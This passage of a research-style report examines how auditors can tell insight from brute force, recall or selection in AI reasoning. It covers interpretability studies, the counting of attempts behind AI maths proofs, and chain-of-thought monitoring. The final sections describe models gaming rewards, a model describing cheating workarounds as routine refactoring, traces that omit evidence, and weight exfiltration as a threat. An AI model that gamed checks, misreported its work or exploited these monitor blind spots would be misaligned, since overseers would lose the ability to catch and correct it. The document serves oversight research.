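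The last-digit path fits this report's definition of insight, at least modestly. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so a table of 100 one-digit sums covers all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Haiku also uses this table outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature helped it predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998.

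Auditors who can only see answers could also test for the two paths. If the rough estimate is too far off, the last digit should still be right, so the answer should be wrong by a multiple of 10. A model that carries digits could make that mistake too by forgetting a carry, but only on sums that involve carrying.

Nikankin and colleagues found a less orderly method in four other models, including Llama3-8B. They used patching to identify a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on simple arithmetic. Within its middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score for 158, and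 together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. We would expect this remaining accuracy if each answer depends on several patterns. When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons gave the right answer slightly less support than usual, though there were no fewer of them.

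This method falls between insight and brute force. The model doesn't go through possible answers one by one, but it doesn't rely mainly on any single fact about numbers either. Nikankin and colleagues likewise place it between a robust algorithm and memorisation. Their result may not apply to all models, because Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as one token and so can't process its digits separately. They also defined the patterns by hand, and other researchers might divide up the same neurons differently.

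*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, offers one such alternative. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add using a version of the clock procedure. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be a separate heuristic or part of a circular representation that repeats every two numbers.

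*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how a readable structure inside a model can suggest the wrong procedure. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but it works out "six months after August" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February, rather than by moving six places round the circle. When the researchers copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying the other way, from the August question into an ordinary sum, produced 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. A probe alone would have found the circle and could easily have led the researchers to conclude that the model moves around it.

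The model does use circles to add, but they suit ordinary decimal numbers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, explains that the model computes in parallel the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10 and some larger numbers. For 6 + 8, the first three remainders are 0, 4 and 4. Feucht and colleagues traced this computation to 28 neurons in one layer, and the model uses these neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. But to change the answer by adjusting the circles directly, they had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size. Goodfire therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete.

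### Looking ahead within a single pass

Chess is a good test of whether a network can also search internally, because the moves it should consider are known. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network of the chess program Leela. The full program searches through many positions, but the researchers used only the network, which takes one position as input and picks a move in a single pass. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't.

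In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations at one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Across the puzzles, doing this at the square of the third move (the player's second) reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. Most other squares had much less effect.

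A probe identified this third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a random network. Together with the patching, this is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues examined only a single line of play, so they didn't show that Leela compares alternatives, which search would require.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) went further and found evidence that the network evaluates several lines of play and processes information up to seven moves ahead. This depth depends strongly on the position. Such computation is closer to search, but still far less than exhaustive brute force.

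The network also doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a logit lens to the same network and found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output was different. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the correct moves involved sacrificing a piece, and the later layers increasingly favoured safer play. When the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An auditor who found only the look-ahead would have misunderstood how the network reached its wrong answers.

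### Calculating behind rows of dots

Language models can use extra tokens for calculation even when the text is meaningless. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing a trace with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use such filler tokens, but only with training designed for the task. More recent large models do it without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18% to 34%.

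Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and examined what happened at the filler positions. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Other questions required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Using the logit lens, the researchers could read the first number early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was not, so it had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

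To test whether the answer depended on this hidden work, the researchers copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one question into another. For sums involving one remembered fact, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, so its answers depended partly on the filler activations but not on them alone.

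Brauer and colleagues also built an automatic method for reading the intermediate values. It used the logit lens to list likely tokens and a language model to interpret the list. The method recovered 82–94% of the values without being told what they were. This is encouraging for auditors, but the tasks had clear intermediate values, and questions in ordinary use might not have them.

The result doesn't contradict Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text, because a row of dots adds positions where the network can work in parallel but adds no layers. The equation results fit this explanation. The intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with or without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. In a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler could let a model check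 several candidates at once, but in these experiments the model used the extra positions to calculate.

### When the text lags behind the answer

A model may also keep writing ordinary reasoning after its answer is settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. They used a probe to read the activations so far, forced the model to answer immediately, and had a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace and either name the answer it pointed to or reply that it couldn't tell.

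The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains harder, graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor matched them only as the model wrote more. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the paper, reports that the best probes averaged 88% accuracy over the whole trace, compared with 25% for guessing. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

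The table shows the difference in how fast the monitor's accuracy and the other method's accuracy changed as the trace went on. A value near zero means both gained accuracy at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
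| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. Because the measure compares rates, it would also be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor, so even there the text didn't reveal everything.

One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative". Goodfire adds that the word isn't meant to imply deception.

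The early answer probably came from recall here, but neither the probe nor an early forced answer can confirm that. How early an answer becomes available also depends on the model. In the smallest model trained to imitate R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. So the same question can require written reasoning from one model but not from another.

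Some of the apparent deliberation was real. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

Boppana and colleagues tested whether such changes of course generally accompany changes in the model's internal prediction. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the rest. These figures support the claim that changes of course are about twice as common when the model is less certain, but not the abstract's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

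The timing was less consistent. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this wasn't true on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also varied with how large a shift had to be to count and how many steps the researchers looked ahead.

These findings are compatible with the sceptical studies of "aha" moments. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that traces with a change of strategy were usually less accurate, and Bulut found that continuing a trace seldom achieved much that a fresh attempt couldn't. A model can be uncertain, change its approach and still get the answer wrong. Boppana and colleagues compared traces of different questions, so harder questions may cause both the uncertainty and the changes of course. "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model hasn't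 settled on an answer, but much weaker evidence that it has just had an insight.

### Who can look inside

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, and most also require the ability to change them. Boppana et al. and Brauer et al. could study very large models because the developers had published the weights. Anthropic did the detailed study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its own model. Developers don't publish the weights of the strongest models, so outside auditors can examine those models' internals only if the developer allows it.

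In the filler-token experiments, Greenblatt could measure how much filler improved the answers of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude models but, without access to their internals, not what they were calculating while they processed it. Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The same methods might work on the closed models, but findings from one model don't establish what another does. For example, researchers have given different accounts of how Haiku and Llama do addition.

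## Counting the attempts behind a published answer

When a developer publishes a solution to a famous problem, readers usually see one proof and perhaps one trace. Even a complete record of what the model computed while writing that trace would leave out the failed attempts.

Suppose only one of 1,000 approaches works, and a model picks one at random at the start of each attempt. The trace of a successful attempt then contains no record of the failed ones.

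If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts don't influence one another, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 10,000 attempts, that chance rises to 99.995%. About ten of those attempts should succeed, and the developer can publish the most elegant one.

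A developer can also spread the attempts over many problems. Suppose a list contains 1,000 problems, and the model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten of them and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is again 1/1,000. If the developer picks one problem at random and makes 1,000 attempts at it, the chance of success is about 1%, because the model can solve only ten of the problems. One attempt at each problem gives a 65% chance of solving at least one. The result would look like long work on one hard problem, though it came from single attempts at a thousand.

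Selection also depends on how well the developer can recognise a correct answer. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct proof and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the others, 1,000 attempts yield about one correct proof and ten wrong ones that the checker accepts. A formal proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, largely removes these errors but doesn't change the number of failed attempts.

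### The unit distance disproof

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A finer grid can give more pairs when there are many points. With a spacing of 1/5, a point well inside the grid is one unit away from 12 others. Four of them are five steps away along the grid lines, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5².

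In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that carefully spaced grids make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number is at most n<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

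Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with numbers from richer systems called number fields, let the degree, or dimension, of these fields grow without limit, and projected the high-dimensional grids onto the plane.

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model without scaffolding for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI tried it on "a collection of Erdős problems", but its announcement gives neither the size of the collection nor the number of attempts. The collection could have been large, since the main website for Erdős's problems listed nearly 1,000 by August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

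Nine mathematicians checked the model's argument, simplified it and added their own comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, states that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, an OpenAI tool. So a single run produced the whole proof, but there may have been many other runs.

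OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest token budget. At that rate, two attempts have a 75% chance of producing at least one proof, and five have a 97% chance. This suggests that OpenAI needed few runs at that budget, although the article mentions the figure in support of the idea that it may have needed many. However, the original run may have had a smaller budget and worse odds. A model can also search within a single run, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the original one filled hundreds of pages.

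The success rate doesn't show how the model did on the other problems in the collection. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, writes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying entire lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. He told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case that experts had tried and missed. This luck was in the choice of problem, so it is compatible with a high success rate on that problem.

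### What the nine mathematicians made of it

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers at first mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that it had found a counterexample, which was "a big relief". A proof seemed to need a major new idea, while a computer might find a counterexample by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". Gowers says he could imagine that this happened, but he doesn't claim that it did.

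Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explains why people had missed the construction. A good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. spend significant time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had repeatedly said he believed it;
3. think it worth a long effort to extend Erdős's construction to other number fields;
4. know enough class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to see that existing results would finish the job.

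Sawin's comments show why the third condition was hard to meet. The natural first step is to choose one other number field and use more and more points from it. Every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a series of ever larger fields would do better. A solver who tries small changes and keeps whatever improves the result would probably have stopped there. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, considered increasing the degree but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He also warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

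Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit, concluding that it is "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and carrying them out. Shankar saw the model run quickly through a vast array of ideas in its chain of thought, most of them aimed at a counterexample, and then work methodically once it reached the crucial one. Shankar therefore describes both a broad search and a structural fact that ended it.

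Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the model's counterexample would have found one themselves if they had spent as much time looking. But they had no particular reason to look. Wood also points out that the published result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

None of them saw the original output. OpenAI released what it calls an abridged version of the chain of thought, which Smithsonian Magazine describes as a "rewritten summary". Shankar's remark about how the model divided its effort therefore depends on the summary having kept the proportions of the original. Dead ends are the easiest part to cut from such a summary and the part an auditor most needs to judge how much the model searched.

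The table lists what an auditor should ask for and what OpenAI and the nine mathematicians have made public about this case.

| What to ask for | Why it matters | Unit distance disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, with token budgets | Gives N, and with the number of successes an estimate of p | No number for the original; about half of later runs succeeded at the largest budget |
| Problems tried and dropped | Shows how much selection took place between problems | "A collection of Erdős problems" |
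| Tools and set-up | Search may take place in code or be shared among agents | General-purpose model without scaffolding for proof search |
| Human hints, including the full prompt | A few words can remove most of the search | No human help after the model received the problem, according to Gowers |
| Selection rule | Shows who or what discarded the failures, and on what grounds | Experts checked the proof; OpenAI doesn't explain how it picked out this output |
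| Raw traces, including failed ones | Show the dead ends and how the crucial idea arose | Abridged chain of thought only |

An auditor needs the exact prompt because encouragement and mathematical help can look alike. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after its users told it not to give up. That instruction contains no information about graphs, although it suggests that a solution exists. Goldberg's *Mathematics and AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt for such work that includes the phrase "perhaps building on Y and Z". If Y and Z are the right two papers, the user has supplied part of the insight.

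### Measuring difficulty by the size of the hint

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. His research group in Cambridge calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after a measure of information based on the length of the shortest description. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so there are 2<sup>k</sup> possible hints of k bits.

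Experts can always do without a hint by trying every possible one. Gowers therefore adjusts the score to something like

2<sup>k</sup> + t,

where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hint. Suppose that t is 1,000, in units of the time it takes to try one hint. A ten-bit hint gives 1,024 + 1,000 = 2,024. A 30-bit hint gives 1,073,741,824 + 1,000, and the time for reconstruction hardly matters. At one hint a minute, trying all the ten-bit hints would take 17 hours, and trying all the 30-bit hints about 2,000 years.

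The longer the hint a proof needs, the more attempts it takes to guess it blindly. A model guessing a ten-bit hint has one chance in 1,024 per attempt, close to the p of 1/1,000 used earlier, so a thousand attempts could well be enough. With a 30-bit hint, even 10,000 attempts have only about one chance in 107,000 of succeeding. Repeated blind guessing can therefore explain a proof only if the hint it needs is short.

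Gowers lists three hints, the third suggested by Sawin, that might have led an expert towards the unit distance disproof. He imagines a "hint book" in which common advice has short codes. He doesn't give totals, so the bit counts in the table are invented to show how the measure works. Prime ideals are the counterpart of prime numbers in a number field, and a prime ideal's norm measures its size.

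| Hint | What affects its length | Bits (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a counterexample | One of two options, but surprising to experts who believed the conjecture | 4 |
| Take the best known construction and generalise it | A standard move | 4 |
| Try number fields of increasing degree, but work with prime ideals of bounded norm | More specific, though number fields are already under discussion by this point | 10 |

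The first hint counts as four bits if experts gave the conjecture only a one-in-16 chance of being false, but it would count as one if they had thought both outcomes equally likely. The 18 bits in total give 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, combinations. Sawin thought the third hint probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise. If experts needed another five bits, the number of combinations would rise 32-fold to 8.4 million, so small errors in estimating the bits change the score a lot.

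The total seems fairly short to Gowers, since many of the ideas were already in the literature. He guesses that experts would have needed a much longer hint to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related problem about distinct distances, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. If he is right, that would partly justify his relief.

He also names several weaknesses. The score leaves out the time needed to explore the tree of possible hints. If each wrong hint in the ten-bit example took as much time as the right one, the total would be about a million instead of 2,024. Some hints are short but very surprising, so their length understates their value. The result also depends on who the experts are, how motivated they are, and what counts as an exercise. Gowers thinks refinements could fix some of these problems, but nobody has yet turned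 the measure into a procedure that gives the same score regardless of who applies it.

An auditor can still use a rough version of it by giving hints to a model that fails without them. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove Erdős's conjecture with a small hint, which supports Gowers's view that the missing information was short. A model that blindly guessed one 18-bit hint in each run would succeed about once in 262,144 runs, but the internal model later succeeded in half of its runs. Either it tested a great many ideas within each run, or it was far better than chance at picking promising ones. The raw traces would help an auditor tell which.

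Gowers returned to this difference three months later in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He calls the ability to sense progress and drop unpromising lines a "nose", and suspects that current models have less of it than good mathematicians and make up for this with speed and broad knowledge. He says the question is hard to settle because an idea that seems to require deep thought may come from an argument already in the literature. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have had limited access to the mathematical literature. A proof would convince him if it were as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had thought of trying.

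### Other results from 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a written proof and a Lean version. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. If each agent could test one hint a minute, they could test 52.8 million hints, enough to cover every 25-bit hint but not every 26-bit one. But agents that share results aren't separate attempts, so an auditor would also need to know how they divided the work and what they shared.

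This case also involves a dispute about human hints. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had just announced a related result with Levent Alpöge and accused OpenAI of misconduct. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even a rumour that a method works can be a valuable hint. After the unit distance result, Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems. Bloom had already thought about that problem a good deal, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that people try a bit harder once they know something might be possible.

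The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in July with Anthropic's model Fable, is only a few lines long. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map meets a certain condition on its derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* suggests that the model combined learned intuition with extensive computational search. The two accounts are compatible if intuition narrowed the candidates enough for a search to succeed, but readers can't tell from the published lines how much intuition and search each contributed.

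Everyone agrees that people and AI systems use search to find elliptic curves of high rank. A curve's rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so a human insight had already narrowed them.

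On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it too. The second version proves the same theorem in less than a two-hundredth of the length, so the length of a proof can't measure the insight needed to find it. The shortening might reflect a better idea or just the removal of repetition, and only comparing the two arguments could show which. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so a full account would have to include that guidance.

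### Whether a proof has to convey understanding

Some mathematicians have a more basic objection to these results than the missing records. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can understand and share them. Anyone with enough training can in principle check such a proof and see why the theorem holds, without taking anyone else's word for it. A formal proof spells out every inference, but a person may be unable to follow the whole. Goldberg compares reading one to following directions that specify each footstep and each pebble to avoid, so that the walker arrives without having learned the route.

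In September, 25 Fields medallists made a similar argument in a declaration that Tao published on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem reliably brought new ideas, and the medallists fear that mass-produced answers will break this link.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers agrees that there is a crisis and that people learn a lot from working on a problem even if they fail, but he objects to treating understanding as the one right goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a means. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both. For someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis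 is true, the Lean proof answers the question, whether or not anyone finds it enlightening.

A proof's value to readers is separate from how the model found it, so auditors don't have to take sides. Goldberg says the Jacobian counterexample "doesn't really teach us anything", but Tao's remark suggests that finding it took more than brute force. Conversely, a developer could find a proof through a huge search and then have a model write an illuminating explanation.

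The unit distance proof falls somewhere in between. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" when asked whether it has improved our understanding of discrete geometry. It shows that number theory has more to contribute than people had suspected, but it doesn't introduce powerful new geometric tools. People have also made the proof clearer. The model's argument used many ordinary primes and had to balance their number against the growth of the number fields. Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough, and Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" on this point. An auditor who judged the model by their shorter version would credit it with Sawin's insight as well as its own.

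## Deciding what a chain-of-thought monitor can be trusted to see

Nine mathematicians examined the unit distance proof, but most AI output is not checked as closely. Developers therefore use monitors, which are people or other models that check traces for misconduct or errors. An automated monitor can read every trace, and the developer can then block a suspicious response, replace it or pass it to a person.

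Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, give two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought might work. On some tasks, the model can't succeed without writing its reasoning down (necessity). On others, it could, but it tends to write its reasoning down anyway (propensity). Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards or manipulated data have often written things like "Let's hack" in their traces. Nobody knows how many of these admissions came from necessity and how many from propensity. The difference matters because the next model may not have the same habit of writing its reasoning down, whereas the need to do so lasts as long as the network's basic design.

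### The argument from necessary computation

The case for relying on a monitor depends on four claims:

1. A computation with too many dependent steps to fit inside the network has to pass through the written text.
2. The monitor can understand that text.
3. The behaviour it is looking for requires such a computation.
4. It draws the right conclusion from what it reads.

The claim about dependent steps is the firmest, because it follows from how a transformer works. It would not hold for models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, and researchers have started to build such models. Even in a transformer, it guarantees only that some of the work appears in the text. Korbak and colleagues concede that the trace for a hard task could contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part happened inside the network.

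Nothing in a model's design guarantees that people can read its chain of thought. Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in their ordinary senses, but further reinforcement learning could change that. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score traces for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning they contain. These scores can help detect a decline, but they can't establish that a trace is faithful. If a model remembered the answer to the chessboard puzzle and wrote a clear colour argument to go with it, its trace would score well on both measures.

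The third claim often fails in an audit for insight. In the locker puzzle, simulating the students without tools takes a long trace, but the divisor argument, recall and a leaked answer all need very little text. A monitor can therefore recognise written brute force fairly easily, but it cannot tell insight from recall or a leaked answer when the trace is empty.

The claim is more plausible for serious misconduct. Korbak and colleagues expect that many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, would take a lot of planning. They leave open whether this is true of the most serious harms in general. An agent with enough access could do damage in a single step that needs little thought.

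*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts monitoring failures into three kinds. The trace may lack the relevant information, the trace may contain it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear trace. Missing information is the most serious failure because a better monitor can't recover it.

### How much fits inside the network

The argument doesn't establish how long a computation has to be before the model must write it down. Researchers estimate this with a "time horizon", which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The horizon for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that the new figure may be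 too high if some of the problems were in the training data.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and puts Astra's horizon without a chain of thought ("no-CoT") at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The uncertainty is large because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the tests were too easy to find its limit. On the short-answer tasks alone, the estimate was 2.5 hours, but it fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The same team had earlier predicted that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

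The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning on some of these tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC puzzles, first version | 28 | 92 |
| ARC puzzles, second version | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku | 3 | 15 |

Sudoku and KenKen usually require a series of eliminations, and Astra still fails most of them unless it can write out its reasoning. This fits the argument from necessary computation, although Astra also did badly on crosswords, which depend more on knowing words.

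The time a person takes to solve a problem is a poor measure of how many steps a network needs. A student may spend half an hour looking for a trick that takes only three lines to use. A network that recognises the trick at once has to compute only those three lines, and may do so before it produces the next token. A longer time horizon, measured in human minutes, may therefore mean that the model has found shorter computations for more of the answers, and those are the computations a monitor is least able to see. It doesn't refute the claim that long computations must pass through the text.

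Extra text doesn't necessarily help the monitor either. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added 500 counting tokens to the prompt. As with the rows of dots, a monitor would have found no reasoning in those tokens.

An auditor can still learn from an empty trace by first measuring what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Suppose a model nearly always fails newly made problems of a certain kind when it can't write, but gets one problem of that kind right with an empty trace. It probably remembered the answer or found it somewhere, unless that problem has a shortcut that the others lack. This test will work on fewer problems as models become able to solve more of them silently.

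OpenAI expects the decline to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more without a reasoning trace if they predict text better before reinforcement learning or have certain changes to their design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. The paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitors will work.

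### What monitors detect in tests

A direct evaluation has a model perform a task, asks a monitor a question about what the model did, and checks the answer. The OpenAI system card uses three kinds of question:

- **Intervention:** did a change the testers made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- **Process:** which steps did the model take, on a problem with few valid routes, such as one that only certain theorems can solve?
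- **Outcome:** does the model's work have some measurable property, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading?

The process questions come closest to asking whether a model used an insight, but they require problems whose possible routes the testers already know.

OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it detects by the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the trace alone, the actions and final answers alone, or all of these.

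Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer traces generally helped. But monitors reading traces did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra's traces were shorter, often left out or weakened the evidence, and were more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer traces. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument from necessary computation, though the models determined how much they wrote, so tasks with long traces may also differ in other ways.

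In two sets of tasks, the gap remained even in long traces. One set consisted of health questions where the testers' change involved a patient's opinion. The change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the opinion, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers praised the stockings without mentioning their position. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An auditor should therefore read the answer as well as the trace, even when the trace is much longer.

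The monitor itself caused some of the errors. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about getting round a restriction. The monitor had the information but had to recognise what it meant. It also raised false alarms about GPT-5.6 Sol when the model had tried a suspicious step and then undone it.

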